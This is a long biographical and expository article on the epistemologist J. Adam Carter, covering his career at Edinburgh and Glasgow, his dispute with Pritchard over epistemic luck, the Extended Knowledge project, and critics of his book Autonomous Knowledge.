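# J. Adam Carter: career, books and research projects in epistemology

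## From an Edinburgh doctorate to the COGITO centre at Glasgow

J. Adam Carter is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Glasgow and works mainly in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. He has written on how knowledge differs from a lucky guess, when it makes sense to trust other people, and how relying on devices for part of our thinking affects what we know. He took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 2009, returned there as a postdoctoral fellow in 2013, moved to Glasgow in 2017 and co-founded the COGITO Epistemology Research Centre a year later. His University of Glasgow staff page, *Professor J Adam Carter*, lists 181 publications, including the books *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) and *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024).

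### Knowledge, luck and skill

Carter's doctoral thesis, *Value of knowledge and the problem of epistemic luck* (2009), opens with a reader who has to return *Don Quixote* fifty pages before the end and happens to guess the ending correctly. The example shows that someone can have a true belief, in this case about Quixote's fate, without having knowledge.

For a long time, philosophers usually took the missing ingredient to be justification. On this account, a person knows something when the belief is true and the person has good grounds for it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published short counterexamples, and philosophers have been producing more ever since. Duncan Pritchard, who was then at Edinburgh, gives one in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012). Roddy sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep there. The thing he sees is only sheep-shaped, but a real sheep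 is standing out of sight behind it. Roddy's belief is true and his eyesight is good, yet he is right by accident. Epistemologists call this epistemic luck, the kind of luck in reaching a true belief that stops the belief from being knowledge.

Virtue epistemology tries to explain what has gone wrong by looking at the believer's skill. On this view, knowledge is, at least in part, true belief reached through the knower's own intellectual abilities, such as sight, memory or reasoning. Ernest Sosa, one of its founders, compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if the archer shoots with skill. But a skilful shot can still hit by luck, as when one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa therefore adds a third standard and calls a shot apt when it is accurate because it is adroit. Likewise, a belief is accurate when it is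 true, adroit when it comes from a reliable ability, and apt when it is true because of that ability. Roddy's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, since it is true because of a sheep he cannot see, not because of his eyesight.

Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim or calm a frightened horse. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a separate kind of knowledge from knowledge-that, which is knowing that something is the case. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to swim consists in knowing certain facts about swimming. Carter is an anti-intellectualist, and one of his approaches to the dispute concerns luck. In a paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, he and Pritchard reason that if know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, the two should share their epistemic properties, and one can check whether both are compatible with the same amount of luck.

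### The thesis and the first posts

Carter wrote the thesis in a department that Pritchard had joined in 2007, and where Pritchard led the epistemology group. It deals with the convictions that knowledge is worth more than mere true belief and that it excludes luck. The question of its worth goes back to Plato's *Meno* and had regained popularity in the 2000s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts. In *Value of knowledge and the problem of epistemic luck*, Carter complains that separate groups of philosophers had worked on the two convictions with little contact. In his view, those interested in value described what is good about knowledge but could not explain why a known belief is so secure against error. That security was described by the philosophers interested in luck, in terms of what would have happened to the belief had circumstances been slightly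 different, but they could not explain why it should matter. He thought it naive to build a theory around one conviction and expect the other to follow from it, and proposed that both should determine the conditions for knowledge.

According to Academia Europaea's *J. Adam Carter*, he was then a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Geneva in 2010, a fixed-term lecturer at Queen's University Belfast in 2011–12, and a visiting assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology in 2012–13. His papers from these years stay close to the subject of his thesis, dealing with luck, scepticism, the value of knowledge and the standards for asserting something.

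### The 2013 argument with Pritchard

Carter's position at this point is clearest in a paper he published in *Erkenntnis* in 2013, in which he criticises Pritchard. He thanks Pritchard for comments on the draft, along with Emma C. Gordon, later a frequent co-author, and the epistemology group at Geneva.

Pritchard had once tried to explain knowledge through safety alone. A belief is safe if, given how the person formed it, it could not easily have been false. He came to think that safety is not enough because of cases like Temp, who reads the temperature off a broken thermometer. The readings fluctuate at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches them. Temp's beliefs are safe because they are bound to be true, but their truth has nothing to do with his abilities. Pritchard concluded that knowledge also requires an ability condition.

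Sosa and John Greco, another leading virtue epistemologist, had hoped that the ability condition would be enough to define knowledge. Pritchard disagreed, citing the case of Barney, who sees a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, nearly everything else in the district that looks like a barn is a painted façade, and he could easily have been looking at one of those. Most epistemologists at the time agreed that Barney does not know he is looking at a barn. Yet, unlike Roddy, he seems to be right because of his eyesight. Pritchard calls this environmental luck and concludes that neither ability nor safety guarantees the other. His definition therefore requires both. A person knows something if and only if the person has a safe true belief that is the product of the relevant cognitive abilities, so that the safe success is to a significant degree to the person's credit.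 He named the view anti-luck virtue epistemology.

In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter accepts the Temp case but objects to the use of Barney. He argues that "believing truly" can name two different successes, either that *I have* a true belief (the agent-focused sense) or that *my belief is true* (the belief-focused sense). Agent-focused luck is harmless. If a computer glitch assigns a student to the better of two history professors, she is lucky to pick up an obscure fact about Napoleon, but she still knows it. Belief-focused luck prevents knowledge, because it is a fluke that the belief is true, given how the person formed it. Carter argues that if belief-focused success is what must not depend on luck, it should also be what must depend on ability, since it would be odd for a theory to switch between the two senses.

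The distinction changes the verdict on Barney. He may well deserve credit for having a true belief, but Carter argues that he doesn't deserve it for the truth of the belief he formed. On Carter's test, a success is not primarily to the credit of a person's skill if the attempt would still fail in most nearby possibilities where the skill contributed just as much. In his example, a golfer named Phil hits a fine three-wood from 300 yards and the ball drops into the hole. Phil deserves credit for a clean shot that finished near the pin, but nobody, including Phil, thinks his skill put the ball in the hole. Carter says the same of Pritchard's example of an archer who randomly picks the only target in a row without an invisible forcefield around it. He then applies the point to Barney, whose eyesight did nothing to ensure that he was looking at a real barn. On the belief-focused reading, Barney's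 true belief is therefore not a cognitive achievement, so Pritchard can no longer use the case as an example of ability without safety.

The distinction is real, and the appeal to symmetry has some force, but the test for credit is weaker. Checking whether an attempt would have failed in most nearby possibilities, with the skill held fixed, is very nearly the same as checking whether the success was safe. A defender of Pritchard can reply that Carter has put a safety requirement into the definition of credit without showing that ability ensures safety, and that the theory therefore still has two conditions, one contained in the other. Sosa's view does not fit the argument neatly either. Carter supports his reading by pointing out that the leading virtue epistemologists deny knowledge in cases like Barney's, but he acknowledges in a note that Sosa denies only "reflective" knowledge, which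 requires an apt grasp of the aptness of one's own belief. For Sosa, a belief that could easily have been false can still be apt, and can count as a more basic, "animal" kind of knowledge.

Carter leaves aside another case, in which Jenny steps off a train in a strange city and asks the first person she meets for directions. On most views she comes to know the way, although the credit for her being right belongs mainly to the person she asked. Pritchard observes that making the demand for credit strict enough to deny Barney knowledge makes it harder to grant Jenny knowledge. Carter wanted only to remove the support for one premise, not to defend the whole theory, and he ends by calling it a live question whether virtue epistemology can handle both cases with a single condition. This is a curious position for someone whose thesis had warned against deriving one conviction about knowledge from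 another, although the thesis paired luck with value and the dispute with Pritchard pairs it with ability.

Pritchard does not seem to have published a reply to the paper, but he did not give up the critique. In a 2016 interview for the monthly philosophy magazine The Reasoner, he described a 2014 article with his Edinburgh colleague Jesper Kallestrup as a refinement of it, and said that he now preferred to speak of risk rather than luck. Carter also returned to the problem. In *Robust Virtue Epistemology as Anti-Luck Epistemology* (2016), he reviews several recent attempts to show that the ability condition can secure safety, finds that they fail, and proposes a new one. By then Carter and Pritchard were regular co-authors, and Carter's publication list, *J Adam Carter*, includes three joint papers on know-how from 2015 alone.

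### Back to Edinburgh, and on to Glasgow

Carter had returned to Edinburgh in 2013 as a research fellow on the Extended Knowledge project, which Pritchard led. He was still a postdoc at Eidyn, the university's philosophy research centre, when he wrote a profile for The Reasoner in November 2016, although Academia Europaea lists his Edinburgh post as ending in 2015 and shows no other post until Glasgow in 2017. From August 2016 he worked on Philosophy, Science and Religion Online, a project funded by the Templeton foundation, and helped to create a free online course. Coursera's *Dr J Adam Carter* lists him as a teacher on all three parts of the resulting series. He also directed a pilot project on the epistemology of education and ran Eidyn's fortnightly epistemology seminar.

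His first book, *Metaepistemology and Relativism*, appeared in 2016. Epistemic relativists hold, roughly, that whether a belief counts as justified or known depends on a standard, and that no standard is uniquely correct. Carter argues that the traditional arguments for this view fail because they give no reason to prefer relativism to scepticism, the view that we know little or nothing. He thinks a newer version, which John MacFarlane and others base on how the word "knows" works in language, avoids that objection, but he raises others against it. Meanwhile, he was finishing a book on know-how with Ted Poston, published in 2018, and planning another on understanding with Gordon. He explained in the profile that he "can't stand having an idea" without trying to write it up, which he called probably a blessing and a curse.

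Glasgow appointed him Lecturer in Epistemology in 2017. He became Reader, the rank below professor, in 2020 and Professor of Philosophy in 2023. He also won several large research grants over the same years.

### COGITO

Carter founded COGITO in 2018 with Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, both epistemologists at Glasgow. Simion had arrived from Cardiff that year. According to its web page, University of Glasgow's *Cogito*, the centre aims to produce and spread first-rate work in contemporary analytic epistemology. Its members are Glasgow's staff and doctoral students in the field. Besides the three founders, the page lists sixteen faculty members, nine affiliated or visiting philosophers and twenty-eight research students. Many of Carter's co-authors are among them, including Gordon, Timothy Kearl, Christopher Willard-Kyle and Oscar Piedrahita.

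COGITO holds international conferences, runs a speaker series and takes in visiting researchers and doctoral students. According to Simion's curriculum vitae, Academia Europaea's *Mona Simion*, the three founders raised money from a university fund for talks on "Knowledge and Society" in 2019 and "Epistemic Risk" in 2020, and Simion obtained a grant for a joint conference on uncertainty and rationality with Arché, a philosophy research centre at St Andrews.

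Sources differ on Carter's title at the centre. The centre's own page lists Simion as Director and Carter and Kelp as Deputy Directors. Carter's profile at Academia Europaea and the summary of his career in Academia Europaea's *Curriculum Vitae* both list him as Co-Director since 2018. The centre's page is the better authority on its own offices, so Deputy Director is probably the formal title and "co-director" a looser way of saying that the founders run the centre together. Simion's curriculum vitae also uses both terms, listing her as Director from 2022 in one line and Co-Director from 2022 in another. She was a Deputy Director before 2022, so the first Director was probably Carter or Kelp, though neither the centre's page nor Carter's profile shows which.

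### Editorial work and honours

Carter has co-edited *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, a leading general philosophy journal, since January 2025. He also co-edits the epistemology series of Cambridge Elements, which are short books, and co-chairs a series that Oxford University Press publishes with the British Society for the Theory of Knowledge. Academia Europaea lists a book by Sosa as the first volume under contract for the Oxford series. Carter is also the society's treasurer, an area editor of the journal *Ergo* and, according to PhilPeople, the editor for epistemic luck at PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy.

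The *Philosophical Quarterly* essay prize, which Carter won for "De Minimis Normativism", is the closest of his prizes to his early work. The paper offers a new theory of what Sosa calls full aptness, which is success guided partly by the performer's own sound judgement about the attempt. Carter gives the year of the award as 2019, while Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars and scientists, gives it as 2020; the journal printed the essay in 2021. *The Philosopher's Annual*, which picks ten papers a year from the whole of philosophy, chose "Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization" from those of 2018. A report to the United Nations General Assembly has cited his research in connection with his advice on freedom of thought. In 2026 Academia Europaea, to which Simion also belongs, elected him an ordinary member in its section for philosophy, theology and religious studies.

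## The Extended Knowledge project at Edinburgh, 2013–2016

The project that brought Carter back to Edinburgh was about extended cognition, the thesis that things outside the brain and body, such as a notebook or a phone, can do part of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its best-known defence in *The extended mind* (1998), where they wrote about belief. Researchers on the Edinburgh project studied what the thesis implies about knowledge.

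### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there as well. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was available in her memory. Otto's notebook serves the same function, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked up the address, and that the notebook entry is part of that belief.

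Clark and Chalmers's argument relies on the parity principle, which says that if we would readily call a process thinking if it happened in the head, then it is also part of thinking when it happens outside the head. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and accepts what he reads without a second thought. Not every handy source of information meets these conditions. Otto also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. They answer the objection that someone could take the notebook away by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that this possibility does not deprive her of the belief. Critics such as Robert Rupert say instead that Otto's thinking is embedded, meaning that it depends heavily on the notebook but does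 not include it.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, does Otto know where the museum is before he looks it up? Virtue epistemologists usually assume that the abilities that produce knowledge are in the head. Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at Stirling, discusses the resulting problem in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*. Seneca mocked Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who bought slaves to memorise the poets for him and considered their learning his own.

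### Pritchard's answer

Pritchard took up the problem in a 2010 paper, "Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis". In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, he said he believed it was the first paper on the epistemology of extended cognition. In the paper, he argued that virtue epistemology can accept extended cognition if it gives up the assumption that a person's abilities stop at the skin. But the person must have integrated the device into their cognitive character, the settled abilities and habits they use to form and check beliefs.

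Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp shows why reliability alone is not enough. A surgeon has secretly implanted a chip that gives Truetemp accurate beliefs about the temperature. He has no idea where these beliefs come from and has never checked them, and most epistemologists deny that he knows what the temperature is. If he found out about the chip, tested it against a thermometer and learned when to rely on it, it would begin to look like one of his abilities. Otto is already in this better position, since he chose to keep a notebook and writes the entries himself. (Carter later argued that knowledge requires autonomy as well.)

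Pritchard requires only that the person deserve significant credit for being right, because he thought extended cognition did not fit stricter versions of virtue epistemology, on which success must be due primarily to the knower's ability. Krist Vaesen also used extended cognition against these stricter theories, in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* (2011). Christoph Kelp (2011), later a co-founder of COGITO, replied to both that their cases pose no new problem and that virtue epistemologists can deal with them in familiar ways. He seems right that the problem is not new. Jenny, who got directions from a stranger outside the station, owed most of her success to someone else, and no device was involved.

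Clark saw a difficulty in the demand for integration. In *What extended me knows* (2015), he points out that the better a tool works as part of the mind, the less its owner seems to use it with skill. If Otto checked every entry suspiciously, he would deserve more credit for being right, but the notebook would be less like a memory. Clark's solution is that the brain can monitor its sources without the person being aware of it. Any doubt about whether such monitoring earns the *person* credit also applies to ordinary eyesight and memory, which most virtue epistemologists count as abilities.

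### The team and its work

The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder of research in the UK, gave the project £505,482. The University of Edinburgh dates it from 1 January 2013 to 15 February 2016, while the project's website gives 2013–2015. Pritchard led the project, with Clark and Jesper Kallestrup as co-investigators and Carter and S. Orestis Palermos as postdoctoral fellows.

Clark brought the thesis and his knowledge of cognitive science. Kallestrup had worked on mind and language as well as knowledge, and Pritchard described him to Imperfect Cognitions as a bridge between Pritchard's own research and Clark's. Of the two fellows, Carter came mainly from epistemology and Palermos from cognitive science. Pritchard has since moved to the University of California, Irvine, and Palermos to Cardiff and then to the University of Ioannina in Greece. Carter still works with Kallestrup.

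In the first of the project's three phases, the team distinguished several views called "externalism". On one view, the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. On another, what justifies a belief may lie beyond the believer's awareness. Extended cognition differs from both because it concerns where thinking takes place. The second phase dealt with what extended cognition means for knowledge. For example, the team planned to ask how much responsibility a person must take for a belief that a device helps to produce. The last phase covered socially extended knowledge, in which the thinking is spread across a group.

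The project also had practical offshoots. Carter's pilot project on education examined whether a student's devices are only tools or whether student and device together form a larger thinking system. Palermos led another pilot on group knowledge, intended to inform the design of search engines and online encyclopaedias. When the head of an English exam board suggested letting pupils use Google in exams, Carter and Pritchard wrote a piece about the suggestion.

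The team's five members edited two books that Oxford University Press published in 2018, *Extended Epistemology* and *Socially Extended Epistemology*. In a chapter of the first, Fred Adams, a long-standing critic of extended cognition, argues that there is at least one potential case of extended knowledge, in which people who share an intention jointly know what they are going to do. This surprised the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In another chapter, *Extended circularity*, Carter and Kallestrup set out a condition that they think defenders of extended cognition should accept, and argue that attempts to meet it seem bound to be circular.

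### The jokester

Carter's first paper on the subject, *Extended cognition and epistemic luck* (2013), slightly predates the project. *Synthese* received it on 26 December 2012, while he was still at Eindhoven. In it he points out that the parity principle concerns only what counts as thinking. Someone could agree that Otto thinks with his notebook and still deny him knowledge just because the notebook is outside his head. To rule this out, Carter adds an "E-parity" principle, under which a person knows something if they came to believe it by a process that we would readily say gave them knowledge if it went on in the head.

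He then imagines that Otto looks up the time of today's doctor's appointment and correctly reads "noon". A jokester had stolen the notebook and moved all of Otto's other appointments that day back by an hour, but overlooked this one. Otto's position resembles Barney's among the barn façades. Nothing went wrong when Otto formed his belief, but he could easily have been mistaken, so most epistemologists would deny that he knows.

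Carter argues that this verdict conflicts with the parity principle. To test whether a belief is safe, we vary the circumstances but keep the way the person formed it the same. If the notebook is part of Otto's thinking, we must also keep the notebook and its correct entry the same. Otto then gets the time right in nearly all nearby possibilities, so his belief is safe. We can call him lucky only if we treat the notebook as part of his surroundings.

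The verdict also conflicts with E-parity. Carter describes a man with a normal memory who misremembers his other appointments today but clearly remembers that he is seeing the doctor at noon. Carter thinks this man knows when his appointment is, and compares him to Phineas, a railway worker who slips and narrowly avoids an injury that would have muddled his memory of the appointment. Phineas could easily have lost the memory, but he kept it and still knows. If the man with the normal memory knows and Otto doesn't, we seem to be denying Otto knowledge because his notebook is outside his head.

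Counting the jokester as part of Otto's thinking would not help, since we would then have to hold fixed that the jokester overlooked the entry. Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge offers a solution, but only to those who accept the distinction. Carter asks epistemologists to say more exactly what must stay the same when they test for luck, and defenders of extended cognition to find a way to distinguish thinkers from their surroundings. He does not conclude that either side is wrong.

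Both halves of the argument are open to doubt. Even if the notebook is part of Otto's thinking, its entries may not have to stay the same, since when we ask whether someone's memory might easily have misled them, we imagine it with different contents. The comparison with Phineas is also doubtful. He escaped a single accident and his memory is otherwise sound, whereas the other man has all his remaining appointments wrong, and whatever muddled those could easily have muddled this one. If we deny that he knows, we can deny that Otto knows without breaking E-parity. That would make us stricter about memory than most people are, but it seems better than giving up either theory. Carter and Pritchard returned to the equal treatment of inner and outer processes in *Extended Entitlement*, which the project announced in 2014.

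### Hacking as assault

Near the end of their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers remark that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with their person. Carter and Palermos turned this remark into an argument about the law in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016). They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties. If extended cognition is true, a properly integrated device can be such a part, so deliberately damaging it would plausibly be a personal assault. They do not try to prove that extended cognition is true.

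The definition comes partly from an English judgment, according to which bodily injury can include injury to "those parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos stress the second half of this phrase, which identifies parts by their function. But the first half limits the injury to parts of the body, so the judgment gives them less support than they suggest. Their case is stronger when they appeal to the reasons for protecting people from assault, which include protecting their ability to think and choose.

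To decide which devices count, they use a test that Palermos had developed from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. A person and a device form a single system when each continuously affects the other through feedback loops. Looking up a friend's number on a phone fails the test because the influence runs only one way. Observing through a telescope passes because each adjustment changes the image, and the image guides the next adjustment. Carter and Palermos also imagine a hacker whose malware ruins two laptops. The first is brand new. The second belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he thinks. On their view, only the second owner has been assaulted.

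Their most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born unable to see colours and wears a device, fixed to his skull, that turns them into sounds. The UK passport agency let him wear it in his passport photo. In 2012, police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. If they had damaged it and scrambled his perception of colour without touching the rest of him, it would be odd to call this mere damage to property. However, a court could avoid that result by treating the device as an implant, without relying on any theory of the mind.

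Carter and Palermos consider the objection that devices, unlike limbs, are easy to replace. They reply that deliberately injuring someone's leg would still be more than property damage even if bionic legs worked as well as real ones. They admit that, for now, backups often let a new laptop run just like the old one within a few hours, but they think this only moves the problem to attacks on the backups and online accounts. They also consider the objection that damaging a phone causes no pain, and reply that it is possible to assault an unconscious person.

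Hector Omar Ruiz Rivera disputes the whole idea in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* (2026). He argues that the feedback test counts too many things as part of the mind. He also sees a dilemma in the notion of extended assault. Either it just applies a new word to the same damage, or it wrongly assumes that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. The first half of the dilemma is a problem for the laptop example. The second owner has clearly suffered more than the first, but his lost work and the disruption to his life can explain this, and a law could punish the hacker more severely for that reason.

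The test may also exclude the people who need protection most. Carter and Palermos point to patients with dementia or brain damage who use their phones in place of memory, yet they describe storing information and looking it up later as one-way influence. They acknowledge in a note that their test may exclude Otto himself, unless he constantly goes back and forth through his notebook. Palermos has since developed the ethical and legal side of the subject in *Cyborg Rights* (2025). According to Paolo Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights* (2026), the book argues that extended cognition should change how we understand mental privacy and personal integrity.

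### Emotions and internet searches

Carter and Palermos wrote *Extended Emotion* (2016) with Emma C. Gordon. Many philosophers think that emotions are partly cognitive, so that being angry with someone, for instance, involves judging that they have wronged you. The three authors combine this view with extended cognition and argue that some emotions extend beyond the body. Suppose, for example, that Otto's brother cheats him and Otto writes it down. If the entry is part of his belief that his brother cheated him, and the belief is part of his lasting resentment, then the entry is part of his resentment too.

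An obvious objection is that anger is also a feeling, with a racing heart and a hot face. Clark and Chalmers allowed that experiences may depend only on what happens inside us, so one could accept that Otto's belief extends into his notebook but say that the belief only causes his anger. The argument works better for long-standing emotions like resentment, which people have even when they aren't feeling it. Joel Krueger also defends extended emotions in *Varieties of extended emotions* (2014), but he relies on empirical research, especially on how people use music to manage their feelings, and is sceptical of the more radical form of the view.

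Gordon works mainly in applied ethics, especially bioethics, and in social epistemology. According to an Institute of Physics speaker page, she is a lecturer in applied ethics at Glasgow and COGITO's Director of Interdisciplinary Research Collaborations. She and Carter have applied extended cognition to everyday uses of the internet. "Googled Assertion" (2017) uses the idea to explain why telling people something based on information in a gadget is only sometimes misleading.

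Carter and Gordon's 2020 chapter, "Is Searching the Internet Making Us Intellectually Arrogant?", responds to experiments by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, in which people who had just searched the internet rated their own knowledge more highly. Carter and Gordon reply that calling this arrogance assumes that what we know must be in our heads, and that some of these people may have been counting knowledge that really was theirs. Their reply is hard to reconcile with the conditions Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not meet those conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Far more people fit that description today, but someone who has just looked up an unfamiliar fact has not endorsed it before or come to depend on it.

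## Autonomous Knowledge and its critics

A brain implant might one day give people beliefs without any effort of their own. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), Carter considers whether they would then know what they believed. He argues that they often wouldn't, even if the beliefs were true, justified and free of luck, because knowledge also requires autonomy. In his review *Autonomous knowledge*, Chris Tweedt connects the question with Elon Musk's company Neuralink, whose implants are meant to link the brain to powerful computers. Tweedt says that if people took in information this way without coming to know it, they would be less able to succeed at something important to being human.

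### Redesigning Truetemp's implant

Lehrer's Truetemp is a man with a temperature chip in his head. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but the chip also makes him accept each thought without reflection. The epistemologists who deny that he knows the temperature disagree about why he doesn't. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* (2020), a chapter that sets out much of the book's argument, Carter considers each explanation in turn and redesigns the implant so that it no longer applies.

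Lehrer thought Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no belief about whether his temperature thoughts are reliable. William Alston thought it was because Truetemp has no belief that could serve as a good reason for them. So Carter imagines an implant that also gives Truetemp the missing belief and makes him base his temperature belief on it. Carter thinks Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature. If a belief that an implant forces on him isn't knowledge, it is hard to see how more beliefs from the same implant could make it knowledge.

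Greco and Pritchard say instead that Truetemp's belief doesn't come from an ability of his own. For Greco, an ability must be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, which means at least that it is sensitive to the person's other ways of forming beliefs. The original implant works regardless of what else Truetemp thinks. Carter therefore imagines one that rewires his mind so that his temperature beliefs are sensitive to his other ways of forming beliefs, but only because the implant controls those too. Carter denies that this Truetemp knows the temperature either.

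He expects the same of any other condition that links a belief to the truth, including conditions that rule out luck. Someone could always imagine an implant that meets the condition and still bypasses Truetemp's own thinking. If so, a belief can be justified, true and non-lucky without being knowledge, and Truetemp's beliefs fall short because they lack autonomy.

This is an extrapolation from a few cases, and some philosophers dispute even the first. James Beebe thinks the original Truetemp may know the temperature. Jennifer Nagel denies that his beliefs come from a reliable process, since accepting thoughts without reflection is generally unreliable. Tweedt suggests the rewired Truetemp might know the temperature, much as someone with an artificial heart still pumps blood.

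Carter thinks Truetemp would still lack knowledge if he had asked for the implant and paid the surgeon. Choice does affect moral responsibility, since someone who crashes a car after taking hallucinogenic drugs is responsible if he took them freely but not if others forced him to. Carter concludes that knowledge and moral responsibility require different kinds of autonomy. Tweedt compares Truetemp to a student who chooses a reliable professor and then passively accepts whatever the professor says. The student seems to know what he has learned. But he could stop believing the professor if he found good evidence against him, and the ability to give up a belief is part of Carter's definition of autonomy.

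### What makes a belief autonomous

Carter adapts the definition from Alfred Mele's work on moral responsibility. A belief is epistemically autonomous at a given time if and only if its history is free of compulsion. Its history involves compulsion if and only if (i) the person acquired the belief in a way that bypassed or preempted their cognitive competences, and (ii) as a result, they cannot easily enough shed it. To shed a belief is to give it up or at least hold it less strongly.

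Competence is Sosa's term for a disposition to succeed reliably when one is in proper shape and in a suitable situation. Carter explains the need for it with the example of Julian, who is too lazy to study aeronautics. A team offers to implant the facts and lets him veto any he doesn't accept, but he is very drunk and approves them all. Julian has used his cognitive faculties, but not his competences. The same is true of a sober Julian who knows little about the subject and can't look anything up. The word "preempted" covers an infant who receives an implant before developing any competences for it to bypass. The phrase "easily enough" deals with freak possibilities, such as a bolt of lightning that strikes Truetemp in just the right way to rid him of the belief.

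Carter uses two imagined people, Ann and Beth, to argue that whether a belief is autonomous depends partly on its history. Ann read in a book that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her until her mind matched Ann's on everything to do with Roman history. Carter holds that Ann knows and Beth doesn't. Since their minds now match on the subject, he concludes that autonomy cannot depend only on a person's present state of mind. He also doesn't think it depends on whether the person would disown the belief after learning where it came from, as John Christman's account of autonomy would suggest. Someone might disown a good belief about the weather because it came from a meteorologist and he had once been treated badly by one.

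Kurt Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge* (2023), thinks Carter is too quick to deny that Beth knows. If she is an exact mental duplicate of Ann, she now holds the belief by using the same rational capacities, and that may be enough for knowledge however she acquired it. A further difficulty is that Beth's belief seems to count as autonomous under the definition, because it would be easy to shed. Ann could presumably give up her belief if she read a better book, and if Beth's mind is the same, so could Beth. To deny that Beth's belief is autonomous, Carter has to add that the brainwashing makes it hard to shed, but then she and Ann are less alike than he says.

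Carter included the second clause because of another version of Truetemp, who can drop his temperature belief by judging it to be false. This Truetemp freely examines the belief, learns that the implant is reliable and decides to keep the belief. Carter sees no clear reason to deny that this Truetemp knows the temperature. However, the example changes two things, since this Truetemp can give up the belief and has also checked it. The definition requires only that he can give it up. If he could do so but had never thought about the implant, his belief would still be autonomous, although he might lack knowledge for some other reason.

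Tweedt thinks Carter should remove this clause. An implant that controlled all of Truetemp's thinking could also make him drop any temperature belief when he met strong evidence against it. The belief would then be easy to shed and would count as autonomous, but Carter denies that Truetemp is autonomous when an implant has rewired his whole mind. But without the clause, Carter would have to deny knowledge to the man who examined his belief and kept it. It would be better to require that people be able to shed a belief through their own competences. Carter emphasises in the 2020 chapter that the power to revise the belief is "entirely Truetemp's", but he doesn't include this in the definition.

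Lukas Schwengerer objects to the first clause. In *Partially Autonomous Belief*, he argues that competences can be bypassed to varying degrees. He cites an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, who showed people statements such as "Lima is in Peru" in different colours on a white background. People judged more of the statements to be true when the colour made them easy to read. In another experiment, by Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh, people found "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies". Colour and rhyme have nothing to do with truth, so to the extent that they produce a belief, they bypass the believer's competences. But the believer's memory and reasoning also help produce it. Schwengerer concludes that such beliefs are partly autonomous and only sometimes amount to knowledge.

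He is right that the first clause needs to allow for degrees. Many of his examples may still pass Carter's test under the second clause, because people can easily revise a belief about Lima by looking at a map. The harder cases are beliefs that came partly from an implant and partly from good reasoning, and that the person cannot give up.

### Whether autonomy is a separate requirement

Carter claims in the book that the autonomy condition neither follows from nor implies any of the usual conditions on knowledge. Sylvan considers this the book's bold new idea, but thinks Carter hasn't established it. On Sosa's view, a belief is knowledge when it is apt, meaning that the believer's competence explains why it is true. If an implant bypasses Truetemp's competences, his belief isn't apt, so Sosa can deny that he knows without mentioning autonomy. Sosa can also account for the man who examines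 his belief and keeps it, because people can show competence in keeping a belief as well as in forming it.

Sylvan makes a similar point about justification. Some philosophers, including Sylvan, think that a belief is justified only if the person holds it through a competence for responding to reasons. In Sylvan's view, Carter cannot answer by imagining a cleverer implant that compels Truetemp to meet this condition, because that idea is as incoherent as an implant that compels someone to meet Carter's own condition.

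Carter describes the rewired Truetemp as having an ability that the implant compels him to use. If Truetemp is using a competence of his own, the implant hasn't bypassed his competences, and his belief is autonomous by Carter's definition. If he isn't, his belief isn't apt, and Sosa can already explain why he doesn't know. Carter needs a case in which the belief is apt but not autonomous, and it is hard to see how there could be one.

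Carter himself also came close to giving up the claim that autonomy is a separate condition on knowledge. In a note to the 2020 chapter, he says there is good reason to think that justified belief requires autonomy too. If it does, the beliefs in the improved versions of Truetemp aren't justified, so these cases don't show that justified, true, non-lucky belief can fall short of knowledge.

Pritchard, writing about the book in the journal *Inquiry*, also argues that virtue epistemology can already exclude these cases. Their positions were partly reversed in 2013, when Pritchard insisted that knowledge requires two separate conditions and Carter criticised his argument for the second. Pritchard also thinks the definition puts too much weight on how a person acquired a belief. He says an implanted belief becomes autonomous if it is later integrated with the rest of the person's thinking.

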